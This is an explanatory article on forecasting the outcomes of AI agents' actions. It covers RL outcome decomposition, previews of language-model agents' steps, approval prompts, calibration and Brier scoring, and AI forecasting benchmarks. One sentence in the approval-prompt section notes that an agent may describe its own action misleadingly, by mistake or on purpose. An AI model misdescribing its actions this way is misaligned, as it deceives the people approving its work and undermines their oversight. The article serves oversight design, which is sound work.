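The system learns these probabilities without simulating whole runs. It first learns the expected total of the outcome over the next one step, two steps, three steps and so on. Let G_h be the discounted total over h steps, with G₀ equal to zero. After each recorded move, the system adjusts G_h(s, a) towards

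o + γG_{h−1}(s′, a′),

where o is the outcome of the move and a′ is the action the policy would take next. The outcome at step h is then the difference between two totals, with the discount removed:

O_h = (G_{h+1} − G_h) / γ^h.

For action B, the totals over one, two and three steps are 0, 0 and 0.81. The last two differ by 0.81, and dividing that by 0.9² gives 1.00 for two steps after the action.

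The recorded moves can come from an exploring agent that tries actions the policy under study would avoid, because each update still uses the action that policy would take next. The system can therefore learn about the foil as well as the proposed action. Averaging the outcomes of the policy's own runs would not work, because those runs would contain few or no examples of the foil.

A report has to stop after some number of steps H. If outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the value it leaves out is at most γ^H/(1−γ) in magnitude. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 50 steps, this bound is about 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 60, and reaching 0.05 would take more than 750 steps. The bound assumes the worst case, so a small H can still be enough if the task usually ends within H steps.

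Probabilities for single steps can also mislead a reader who adds them up. If a delivery robot has a 20% chance of blocking a corridor at step 3 and a 20% chance at step 4, the chance of any blockage could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. To report the chance of a blockage within an hour, the designer can define the event as the first blockage and record in the state whether one has already happened. The probabilities for the steps in that hour then add up to the chance of at least one blockage.

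### A taxi with limited fuel

The researchers tested the method on a version of Taxi with fuel and traffic. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and one move in ten fails because of traffic but still uses the fuel. The agent earns 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and loses 1 for each move and 100 if it runs out of fuel. After training a near-optimal policy, they trained predictors for six events over 30 steps.

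In one comparison, the taxi with 10 units of fuel would probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and finish more than ten steps later.

In another situation, the policy ranked driving south above driving east. Driving south would probably complete the journey by step 7, but the predicted chance of running out of fuel at step 6 was about 50%. Driving east meant refuelling first and a much longer trip, with a comparable risk of running out at step 5. From the Q-values alone, an owner would have learned only that south was better. An owner who knew the fuel risk might have rejected both routes and sent another taxi.

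This world is small enough that the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities and compare them with the predictions in every state the taxi reached in 10,000 runs. The table gives some of the errors in percentage points, averaged over ten repetitions. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Event | Typical error, chosen actions | Typical error, other actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
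|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of fuel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 17 | 34 |
| Dropping off the passenger | 1.4 | 1.0 | 12 | 44 |
| Moving | 2.2 | 2.4 | 28 | 78 |

The researchers conclude that the predictions are accurate enough to trust. The typical errors are small, which supports this, although that is probably partly because most events are impossible at most steps. The largest errors are a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single report. These were generally larger for actions that the policy wouldn't choose, which are the actions a report uses as foils.

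The errors were also mostly underestimates, because all the predictions start at zero and a low estimate for a short period lowers the estimates for longer ones. A partly trained system would therefore tend to understate risk. The researchers calculated the chance that the run had already ended by subtracting the other probabilities from 100%. Because the other probabilities were too low, this figure was too high, and the researchers sensibly labelled it "terminated/unknown".

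They suggest adding ranges to the predictions and trying the method on continuous problems, such as tuning a radio network. Their test had one destination, one petrol station and one starting place for the passenger.

### Newer systems

Several later systems combine these methods. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a language-model interface that divides an agent's Q-value both by type of reward and over time. The system simulates the most probable future, as van der Waa and colleagues did. A language model rewrites the program that calculates the reward so that it returns each part separately. This saves the designer some work, but the model could split the reward wrongly, so a builder should at least test that the parts add up to the original reward.

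*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines reward types with saliency maps and an analysis of the agent's routes. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) lists splitting the reward as a current method. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) also uses a foil, explaining why a vehicle took a certain road by working out what would have gone wrong on a different route, such as a longer journey.

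People may also have less need to choose concepts by hand. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) cites work from the same year by Kekić and colleagues on learning a small causal model that responds to interventions as a much larger system does. People would still have to work out what the small model's variables mean.

*D'BEAST* (2026) explains a driving agent's choices by its past experiences instead of the outcomes it expects. It describes how to replay the agent's training with one recorded bad experience left out, and measure how the gap between two actions' Q-values changes. This can show an engineer why the agent avoids a manoeuvre, but a passenger who wants to know what the manoeuvre would lead to needs one of the other methods.

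Some of these methods can produce either kind of report, depending on when training happens. A belief map that the agent learns alongside its Q-values records what the agent expected. If an engineer trains the same map later, for a fixed policy and from new experience, it forecasts what that policy will do. The table describes each method as its designers used it.

| Method | Needs a world model? | Must run during the agent's training? | What it reports |
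|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Yes | No | What will happen, if the world model is right |
| Reward decomposition | No | Yes | What the agent expected, by type of reward |
| Embedded self-predictions | No | Yes | What the agent expected and used to choose |
| Belief maps | No | Yes | What the agent expected, by state |
| Temporal Reward Decomposition | No | Yes, but existing agents can be retrained | What the retrained agent expects, by step |
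| Temporal Policy Decomposition | No | No, but it needs new experience of the same environment | What will happen at each step, if the environment stays the same |

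## Making a language-model agent preview its actions

The agents in the taxi and Lunar Lander experiments choose from a handful of moves in worlds with fixed rules. An agent built on a large language model types commands, clicks on web pages or calls other programs, so it has far more possible actions. It also usually has no Q-values that a designer could split by reward type or time step, so a report of what its next step will do has to come from another source.

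Suppose the secretary of a sailing club asks a language-model agent to clear lapsed members from the club's database of 1,400 people. The agent proposes to delete 212 records. Before she approves, the agent can preview the deletion with a dry run, try it on an isolated copy of the database, or use a language model to predict the result in text.

### Three ways to preview a step

In a dry run, a program prints what it would do without changing anything. For example, rsync, a tool for copying files between computers, can list the files it would copy or delete. If the club's database software has a dry-run mode, the secretary gets a list of 212 names and may notice an honorary member who never pays a fee. The list is usually exact, because it comes from the program that will do the deleting. But somebody may renew while she is reading it, so the agent should repeat the dry run just before deleting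 and stop if the list has changed.

Many programs have no dry run, and a dry run covers only the program's own actions. The agent can instead make an isolated copy of the database and the software around it, run the real deletion there, and compare the copy before and after. The comparison would show that deleting a member also deletes that person's mooring bookings, which might not appear in a list of names. The test run would also show whether the command crashes halfway through.

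The copy has to be cut off from the outside world, or the trial could do real damage, but this isolation also limits what the trial can reveal. Suppose an outside mailing service checks the club's database every night and e-mails anyone who has disappeared from it. The service doesn't check the copy, so the trial produces no e-mails.

The third source is a *text world model*, a world model that gives its predictions in text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists web pages, terminal output, responses from other programs and user replies among the things such a model can predict. The simplest version is a prompt that asks a general-purpose language model what will happen next. It needs no copy of the system and can draw on general knowledge, such as how mailing services tend to react to deletions. It is the only one of the three sources likely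 to mention the e-mails, but it might also predict e-mails that nobody will send.

| Source | What it can foresee | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The program's own changes, item by item | Effects on other programs and on people |
| Isolated copy | Everything that happens inside the copied system, including crashes | Outside services, people's reactions, and anything that has changed since the copy |
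| Text world model | Potentially anything, including outside effects | Anything the model doesn't know about this particular system |

Another limitation of most text world models is that they predict only the agent's next observation. The agent will see a page showing 1,188 members, but the e-mails will arrive on other people's screens. A prediction could therefore match the next page word for word and still leave out 212 upsetting messages. A designer who wants the report to include effects on other people has to ask the model about them separately.

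The answers may not be reliable. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gupta and others, which used language models to predict what happens in an organisation's internal systems. The models often missed side effects that spread from one system to another where the agent couldn't see them. Language models also have difficulty predicting people's reactions. Another study in the survey compared 31 language-model simulators of users with 451 real participants, and found that many of the simulators were far too polite and forgiving. A preview of how members will react to being removed would probably be too optimistic as well.

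### One prediction, step by step

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a fixed format to predict the result of an action before taking it. The format is meant to help the agent learn how its environment works, but most of it would also suit a report for a person.

A language model reads the goal, the current observation and the history, and drafts an action. The system adds a few alternatives. A second prompt, the predictor, then receives the goal, the observation, a list of known facts, a list of unknowns and the action to evaluate. The predictor must evaluate exactly that action, and its instructions include "do not propose, edit, select, authorize, or recommend an action". It must not use hidden information about the environment or the score. The table shows its answer format, filled in for the sailing club.

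| Field | Permitted content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | A description | The database removes 212 member records |
| Feasibility | Feasible, blocked or unknown | Feasible |
| Observable change | A change the agent can observe, or nothing | The number of members falls from 1,400 to 1,188 |
| Critical unknown | A missing fact that matters for the decision, or nothing | Whether deleting a member also deletes mooring bookings |
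| Effect on the goal | Advances, neutral, conflicts or unknown | Advances |
| Rules used | Learned rules that support the prediction | None |

Next, the system checks whether any rule it has learned from experience applies and, if so, corrects the prediction. Ordinary program code, not the predictor, then selects the action. After the agent acts, the system compares the prediction with what happened.

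One test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent had to put a cool mug in a cabinet, and it was holding the mug at a countertop across the kitchen from the fridge. A version without learned rules predicted that the command to cool the mug would work. Nothing happened, and the agent did not recover before reaching its limit of 50 decisions. The full version had learned from cooling bread and lettuce that the agent must be standing at the open fridge to cool something. It predicted that the command would have no effect, went to the fridge first, and finished the task in ten decisions.

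The system reuses a rule across tasks only if at least two objects in at least two separate episodes support it. If later observations contradict a rule, the system narrows it or stops using it. This precaution would also be useful in an office, where a supplier can change how a program works without telling its users.

Wang and colleagues also tested the predictions on 1,500 recorded steps that weren't used to learn the rules. In ALFWorld, the predicted state matched the actual state exactly in 76% of cases with the learned rules and 66% without them. In ScienceWorld, a simulated school laboratory, it matched in 64% of cases with the rules and 60% without. The feasibility field was right 85% of the time in ALFWorld and 81% in ScienceWorld. Both are small simulated worlds, and Wang and colleagues leave real software to future work, so the same format may not do as well on the club's database.

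The ban on recommendations is worth copying. If one prompt asks a model both to argue for an action and to predict its result, the prediction may become part of the argument. But the "effect on the goal" field comes close to a recommendation. It depends on how the agent interpreted the goal, and the secretary may not have meant deleting people when she said to clear them out. A report for her should put the outcomes first and could leave this field out.

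The format also has no place for probabilities, a time horizon, irreversible losses or effects on other people, so a builder would have to add them.

### Checking one action or ranking several

Li and colleagues describe two main ways for an agent to use such predictions just before it acts. In a single-action check, the agent proposes one action, the world model predicts the result, and the agent goes ahead only if the model predicts success. According to the survey, this has improved results on web tasks and prevented catastrophic actions.

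The definition of success determines which actions the check prevents. Deleting 212 records succeeds if the records are gone, so the sailing club's agent would pass the check whether or not the e-mails went out. To protect the secretary, the check would also have to stop the agent when the prediction includes a loss she didn't ask for.

An agent can also predict the results of several candidate actions and choose the best. In one system for fixing software, a model writes an imaginary test report for each proposed repair, and the agent runs the real tests only on the repair with the highest score. In another system, if no candidate looks good enough, the system rejects them all with reasons and prompts the agent for new ones.

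Ranking is more useful for an outcome report because it produces predictions for the alternatives. The club's agent may have considered marking the 212 members as inactive before it settled on deleting them. An agent that plans only for itself has no further use for the options it rejected, but the secretary could compare the deletion with the runner-up, whose outcome the agent has already predicted.

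The candidate actions have to differ in ways that matter to the secretary. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) saves computing time by removing candidates that mean the same thing before predicting their results. A report needs the same step, because "delete the records" and "select the records and press Delete" don't give her a choice. *R-WoM* also ranks candidates against one another instead of giving each an absolute score. A ranking puts one candidate first even if all of them are bad, so the list should include doing nothing.

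### How accuracy falls over several steps

Mei and colleagues tested three language models, all now old, on two tasks. In the first, a model saw a web page and an action, and had to pick the page that came next from two options. The wrong option was the most similarly worded page from the same session. The models were right 77%, 81% and 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the second task, the models wrote a complete plan for using a website or program, and another language model judged whether the plan matched a tutorial. Only 50% to 65% of the plans matched, but 85% to 95% did when the models could look up tutorials first.

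Choosing between two pages is much easier than writing a plan from nothing, so the difference between 86% and 65% doesn't show that performance falls over the course of a plan. Tutorials improved the results partly because the judge compared the plans with tutorials. A builder who has the manual for the club's database should still give it to the model.

A third experiment, by Mei and colleagues, varied how many steps ahead an agent looked before choosing an action, from one to four. Without tutorials, the agent's success rate rose up to two steps and then fell. With tutorials, it peaked at about three. The experiment measured completed tasks, not prediction accuracy, but the results suggest that predictions beyond these points did more harm than good.

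The likely cause is that small errors build up, which also limits simulations of a reinforcement-learning agent. If each step is 95% accurate and errors are independent, a preview has a 77% chance of being entirely right after 5 steps, 60% after 10 and 36% after 20. For a 20-step preview to be entirely right 90% of the time, each step would need to be about 99.5% accurate.

Real errors are not independent. If the model wrongly predicts which page will open, almost all its later predictions will be about the wrong page. An error in an unimportant detail, however, may do no harm. The calculation is therefore a rough guide, but it is a good reason to distrust a detailed preview of a long task.

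**Training on the environment** makes a model's predictions much more accurate. Li and colleagues report that language models trained on recorded steps predicted about 99% of single steps correctly in structured simulations such as ALFWorld. The trained models did much worse in an online shop, where far more can happen. Li and colleagues call the advantage of trained models over models that are only prompted one of the most consistent findings in the field.

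Recent work on terminal commands found the same gap. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on almost 500,000 recorded runs of machine-learning programs. The model predicts what a program would print, including any error message, from the program's code, the installed software, a summary of the data and the time limit. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models that were only prompted. The new programs attempted the same 17 tasks as the training programs, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on other kinds of work.

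The model begins each prediction with the expected error type, or "none". The probability it assigns to that answer serves as its confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent generally runs the program and uses the real output. This makes sense when a wrong guess wastes only computing time. But a preview of a deletion is meant to avoid running the command to see what happens, so when confidence is low, the agent should try the command on an isolated copy or ask a person.

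An unreliable prediction can be worse than none. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, gave the same agent either no predictions, perfect predictions or faulty ones. Perfect predictions improved its choice of actions, while faulty ones made it choose worse than it did without any. Their system therefore withholds a prediction if its confidence q is too low, where

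q = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each successive piece of text in the prediction.

A score like this partly measures wording, because a model that is certain 212 records will disappear might have several equally good ways of saying so, which would lower q. Ko and colleagues' system assigns confidence to a specific event, such as a particular error, so its score is easier to explain to a person and to check for calibration. Neither score can replace the probability that a mooring booking disappears.

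### When the reader is a person

In all of these systems, the predictions help an agent choose its own actions. The agent can often recover from a mistake, because it sees the real result a moment later and can try something else. But the secretary may approve the deletion and go home. Before the first irreversible step, she needs to know about mistakes that the agent would never notice.

The decision-maker also needs a much shorter text than the agent does. A web page can take up thousands of words and symbols in the form an agent reads, although a typical click changes only a few items. Some text world models therefore predict only the changes, which is also what a person would want to read. But in one study that Li and colleagues cite, descriptions of changes worked about as well as full pages for predicting a short way ahead and got worse fastest when predicting further ahead. A system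 can track the full state and show the person only the changes.

A preview can get a high accuracy score and still get the most important detail wrong. Li and colleagues describe a predicted page that closely resembles the real one but leaves out the one product the agent was looking for. The secretary would have the same problem with a preview that described the new membership page perfectly but left out the mooring bookings. Builders testing a preview should score the outcomes that would change a reader's decision separately from everything else.

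If the system withholds a doubtful prediction from an agent, the agent decides without it. A report for a person should instead note the missing prediction, with a line such as "No reliable prediction of whether members will receive an e-mail".

The preview must also describe the action that the agent will actually take. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the agent may choose a different action after receiving a prediction, and the world model then predicts the result of the new action. A system that asks for approval needs a stricter rule. If the command changes at all after the secretary approves it, her approval no longer counts and she needs a new preview. The program that runs the commands should enforce this, because the language model might treat the two commands as equivalent.

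An agent may also describe its own action misleadingly, by mistake or on purpose. Output from a dry run or an isolated copy is less likely to mislead, as long as the system copies it directly into the report instead of asking the agent to summarise it.

### Approval prompts

Many coding agents can show a plan before they change files and ask for permission before they run a command. Browser agents often ask before they buy something or send a message. These screens let the user refuse, but most of them describe actions, not consequences. A plan might read "find lapsed members, delete them, update the mailing list", and a permission prompt might show the command itself. The secretary would have to work out for herself that the command will delete somebody's mooring.

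Frequent prompts also stop people from reading carefully. Suppose the club's agent asks for permission 60 times a day and a careful reading takes 30 seconds. Reading every prompt would take the secretary half an hour a day. If one prompt in 600 is harmful, she will see one about every ten working days, after correctly clicking "yes" about 599 times. The harmful prompt will look much like the others, and by then she will probably have learned that reading the prompts doesn't change her answer, which is called *approval fatigue*.

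Many products let users turn off approval prompts for a type of command. This setting usually depends on the command's name, not on what the command will do, so a user who turns off prompts when the agent deletes a temporary file may also let it delete the only copy of a club's accounts without asking.

Developers can easily count how often users approve prompts, but an approval rate of 95% might mean either that the agent makes good proposals and people check them, or that people have stopped reading. A more useful measure is how often people approve something they should have refused. Developers can measure this in a practice environment by mixing some harmful proposals, with accurate previews, into an ordinary session.

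The best way to reduce the number of prompts is to let the agent do most of its work where it can't cause harm. The club's agent could search, test and correct its own mistakes in an isolated copy of the database without asking anyone, and the secretary would see one report before the changes reach the real database. This also helps with compounding errors, because the report would contain the results of steps the agent already carried out in the copy, and the text world model would have to predict only what happens outside the copy.

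An action deserves a full report if it is hard to undo or if it affects people or systems outside the copy. Payments, messages, publication and changes to who has access all qualify. An action also deserves a full report if its preview contains an unresolved critical unknown, even if the action looks routine. For everything else, a log that people can read afterwards is usually enough.

Feng and colleagues warn that agents may not reliably recognise consequential actions, so the agent shouldn't be the only judge of which group an action belongs to. Fixed rules in the program that runs the commands can catch the obvious cases, for example by stopping every payment and every deletion outside the copy. An approval can also have limits. If the secretary approves deleting 212 named records, the program should stop the command before it deletes a 213th.

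For the sailing club, the report could look like this.

| Effect | Delete 212 records | Mark 212 members as inactive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member records | 212 deleted | 212 changed, and easy to change back | Dry run |
| Mooring bookings | 9 deleted, including 3 shared with current members | None affected | Isolated copy |
| E-mails from the mailing service | Probably 212 tonight | Probably none | Text prediction, not tested |
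| Members' regular payments | Not known whether the bank stops them | Not known whether the bank stops them | None |

The secretary could resolve the uncertainty about the e-mails with a test. She could add a made-up member with her own e-mail address, let the mailing service pick up the new record overnight, delete that record, and see the next day whether a message arrives. Wang and colleagues' agent runs small experiments like this itself, but only when the result could change its next decision. They suggest that in real software, where an experiment may be costly or irreversible, such tests should have explicit risk limits or require a person's approval.

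## Checking the predictions against what happens

The sailing club's secretary could check one prediction about one mailing service by deleting a made-up member and waiting for an e-mail. She would learn little about whether to believe the system's next report. Judging that takes a long record of predictions and results, which an organisation can build up if it makes the same kind of decision every day.

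In another invented example, a water company repairs about 4,000 leaking pipes a year. For each leak, a system forecasts what will happen if a crew clamps the pipe, replaces the damaged section or leaves the leak for now. A clamp takes an hour to fit, while a replacement takes a day and closes the road, but the new section rarely leaks.

### Keeping the record

The company should store the whole report before anyone chooses an option, along with the time, the system's version and the data it used. The stored copy should include the options nobody chooses. Each outcome needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way, such as "water at the surface within two metres of the repair".

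Testing a system on old cases is quicker, but the system can have access to the answers. A repair record might include the date of a second visit, which a clerk added after the pipe leaked again. A language model may have been trained on accounts of past public events, and it can't simply ignore what it learned. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment in which researchers told models to pretend they didn't know how events had turned out. This left a 52% gap in their accuracy scores.

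After the repair, the company should record what the crew did, which may not be what the planner chose. A crew that arrives with a clamp may find the pipe crumbling and replace a section instead. If the company scores the forecast for clamping against that result, it will count the dry road as a successful prediction even though the crew never used the clamp. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, point out that physical limits and delays come between an AI system's output and its effects, and that feedback often arrives late or distorted.

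The company then has to find out what happened after every repair, not only the ones that customers complain about. The inspectors shouldn't see the forecasts, because someone who expects a leak may look harder for one.

The company also has to wait until the full forecast period has ended for every forecast in a batch before it scores the batch. Six months after a repair, a 12-month forecast is settled only if the pipe has already leaked again, so scoring just the settled forecasts then would include only pipes that leaked.

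Finally, it should score each horizon and each kind of outcome separately, because errors can cancel out. Suppose the system gave a 20% chance of a leak in 100 forecasts for the next 30 days and in another 100 for the next 12 months. If 10 pipes leaked in the first group and 30 in the second, the combined rate is 20%, but the system's estimate was much too high for 30 days and much too low for 12 months.

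### Calibration curves and the Brier score

The table shows 350 forecasts that a clamped pipe would leak again within 12 months.

| Stated chance | Forecasts | Leaks | Observed rate | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 30 | 15% | 0.130 |
| 30% | 100 | 32 | 32% | 0.218 |
| 60% | 50 | 24 | 48% | 0.264 |
| All | 350 | 86 | 25% | 0.174 |

A calibration curve plots the observed rate against the stated chance. For a perfectly calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Here the curve is above the diagonal at 10% and below it at 60%, so the system's forecasts are too extreme at both ends.

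Results from a small group of forecasts can be misleading. Thirty leaks in 200 cases and three leaks in 20 cases are both a rate of 15%. If a system's 10% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, there will be 30 or more leaks in 200 cases less than 2% of the time, but three or more in 20 cases about a third of the time.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared error:

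Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²,

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always stating 50% scores 0.25. In the 10% row, each of the 30 leaks adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and each of the 170 dry pipes adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. The total is 26, and dividing by 200 gives 0.13.

If the system had stated 15% for all 200 pipes, it would have scored 0.1275. In general, if events happen at a rate q, stating p scores q(1 − q) + (p − q)² on average. The second term, 0.05² = 0.0025 here, is the penalty for miscalibration. To reduce the first term, the system would have to distinguish the pipes that will leak from those that won't.

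Because the penalty disappears when p equals q, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate of the probability. Statisticians call such a scoring rule *proper*. This guarantee can fail if the forecasts influence which action people choose.

If the company fitted 2,000 such clamps, it would have 300 new leaks instead of the 200 it had planned for, even though the penalty is only 0.0025. It should therefore look at the curve as well as the score.

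A Brier score also means little without a baseline. A system that always states 1% for an event that happens 1% of the time scores 0.0099, which looks excellent but requires no skill. For the pipes in the table, always stating the overall rate of 25% would have scored 0.185, so the system's 0.174 is only a 6% improvement.

Simple baselines can be hard to beat. Ko and colleagues, whose model predicts the output of machine-learning programs, tried copying the validation score of the most similar earlier program. The copied score was within 5% of the real one for 56% of new programs. Their trained model was that accurate for 78% of programs. They also prompted two much larger language models without further training, and the better one was that accurate for 19%.

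If a system's errors follow a steady pattern, a builder can correct them. *Platt scaling* fits a straight line that turns the old log-odds into new ones:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)).

For the water company, a = −0.34 and b = 0.64 would change a forecast of 10% to 15%, 30% to 29% and 60% to 48%. The builder should fit a and b on one period's forecasts and test them on the next. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, this kind of correction improved AI systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions in Metaculus tournaments.

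### Forecasts for options nobody chose

A company that chooses one of several possible repairs learns what happened after that repair, but not what would have happened after the others. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) therefore distinguishes between a forecast's correctness for actions whose outcomes people can observe and its correctness for the rest. If a system is scored only on observed outcomes, its forecasts for the rejected options could be random without lowering its score.

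The missing results also make excessive pessimism harder to detect than excessive optimism. If the system is too optimistic about clamping plastic pipes, planners will choose clamps, the pipes will leak, and the record will show the error. But if it forecasts a 70% chance of a leak when the true figure is 10%, planners will never clamp a plastic pipe. The company will close roads unnecessarily and have no results to correct the forecast.

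When two options are about equally good, one remedy is to have a computer pick between them at random and record the probability it used. The company then gets results for both options on similar pipes.

It has to weight those results if the probabilities differ. Suppose the company has 400 leaks under main roads and 600 under side streets, and the computer assigns clamps to 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, or 80 and 480 pipes. If the clamp forecasts have a Brier score of 0.25 on main roads and 0.10 on side streets, the plain average over the 560 clamped pipes is 0.12. Side streets dominate this average because they got most of the clamps. Inverse probability weighting, the method that corrected the hospital's death rates, counts each clamped main-road pipe 5 times and each clamped side-street pipe 1.25 times. This gives an expected score of 0.16 across all 1,000 leaks.

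Weighting doesn't help if nobody ever clamps a pipe under a main road, because there are no cases to weight. A clamped pipe that had only a 1% chance of being clamped would count 100 times, so one odd result could swing the whole score. If planners made the choices instead of a computer, the company has to estimate the probabilities, and confounding can distort the scores as it distorts the forecasts. Randomisation is also unacceptable when the wrong choice could do serious harm.

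Some environments allow a full test of predictions because a builder can go back and try every option. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute use Freeciv, a strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on as many times as they like to see the range of outcomes for each choice.

### Harms too rare to count

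Replacing a section of pipe can let dirty water into the supply. Suppose a water company has replaced 3,000 sections without contaminating anyone's water. If each replacement independently carries a risk r of contamination, the chance of a clean record is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 0.1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about one in 1,000. For n trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the risk is roughly 3/n.

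At 1,000 replacements a year, a risk of one in 1,000 would still mean about one contamination a year. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 replacements without a contamination, which would take 300 years.

Brier scores don't help here. Over the 3,000 repairs, a system that stated a risk of zero would have a perfect score of 0, while one that stated 0.1% would score 0.000001. Until the first accident, a system that leaves out the danger gets the better score.

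Techniques that help in forecasting tournaments can make outcome reports less accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 38% of the prize-winning builders in an autumn 2025 tournament set a minimum and maximum for their systems' forecasts, and that among the winners, those who did so tended to score higher. These limits reduce how much one overconfident mistake can hurt a score. But in an outcome report, a minimum of 1% would cause a risk of one in 10,000 to be reported as one in 100.

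Counting warning signs is more informative than waiting for accidents. If the pressure drops in 2% of replacements, and experiments suggest that one in 100 of these drops lets in dirty water, the estimated risk is 0.02%. The company can check the 2% figure within months, but the one-in-100 figure depends on the experiments, and the calculation omits contamination from other causes. The report should also give the direct evidence: "There was no contamination in 3,000 replacements, so the risk could be as high as one in 1,000." This bound applies only to replacements like those in the record.

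### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A system can make unbiased forecasts for every option and still overestimate the one people choose. Suppose the company compares 100 repair schedules, each of which would really save £50,000 a year. The forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of £10,000. The average forecast is about right, but the highest of the 100 will be about £75,000 on average. If the company picks that schedule, it will save on average about £25,000 a year less than it expected.

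Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. The highest forecast is likely to be a large overestimate, and the effect grows with the number of options. If the errors were the same, the highest forecast would be about £8,500 too high with three schedules to choose from and £15,000 too high with ten. An agent that generates dozens of actions and shows a person only the one with the highest forecast is therefore likely to overstate that action's benefits.

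The remedy is to shrink each forecast towards the average of the group:

adjusted forecast = average + k × (forecast − average), with k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The 100 schedules are all equally good, so τ and k are zero, and every adjusted forecast is £50,000.

Real options usually differ in how much they save. If the true savings have a standard deviation of £10,000, the same as the forecast errors, k is 0.5. The highest of 100 forecasts would then average about £85,000, while the schedule behind it would save about £68,000 on average. Halving the forecast's distance from the £50,000 mean removes this average overestimate.

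Shrinking can also change which option looks best. Suppose schedule A has a forecast of £80,000 and an error of £20,000, while schedule B has a forecast of £65,000 and an error of £5,000. With τ still at £10,000, k is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The adjusted forecasts are £56,000 and £62,000, so B is the better choice.

The builder can estimate σ from past forecasts, then subtract σ² from the variance of the current forecasts to get τ². Shrinking doesn't correct an error that all the options share, such as an outdated wage rate. The company should check calibration separately for the options it chose, because forecasts that are accurate across all options can still be too optimistic about the chosen ones.

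When a real trial takes few resources, running it is safer than relying on the prediction. Ko and colleagues run any program whose predicted score is the best so far, regardless of their model's confidence in the prediction.

### How well AI systems forecast public events

Few organisations have published long records of forecasts about their own actions. Much more evidence exists on how well AI systems forecast public events, such as elections and company results. By late 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

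ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists ForecastBench's 2024 results. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), the general public 0.121, and the best language model 0.122, even though the model could see a crowd's forecasts.

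In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed 2024 baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

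Another criticism concerns the market questions, for which entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 entrants did worse than they would have by copying that price. After a correction for testing 527 entrants at once, no entrant, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, did significantly better than copying.

Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by giving the same new questions to AI systems and its professional forecasters. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the top ten AI systems. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

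| Tournament | AI team's score | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In spring 2026, Metaculus used 99 shared questions, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could still have a modest advantage. The AI team did worse on yes-or-no questions and better on numerical ones, but Metaculus warns that there were few questions of each type. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

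AI systems have also won open competitions. They took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results. Luck affects who wins among hundreds of entrants more than it affects a comparison between two teams chosen in advance, so the Metaculus team results are probably the best evidence that the gap is now small.

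### From public questions to the effects of an action

Most public questions are about what will happen rather than what would happen if somebody took a particular action. A water company therefore can't assume from these results that the top system's forecasts about pipes will be reliable.

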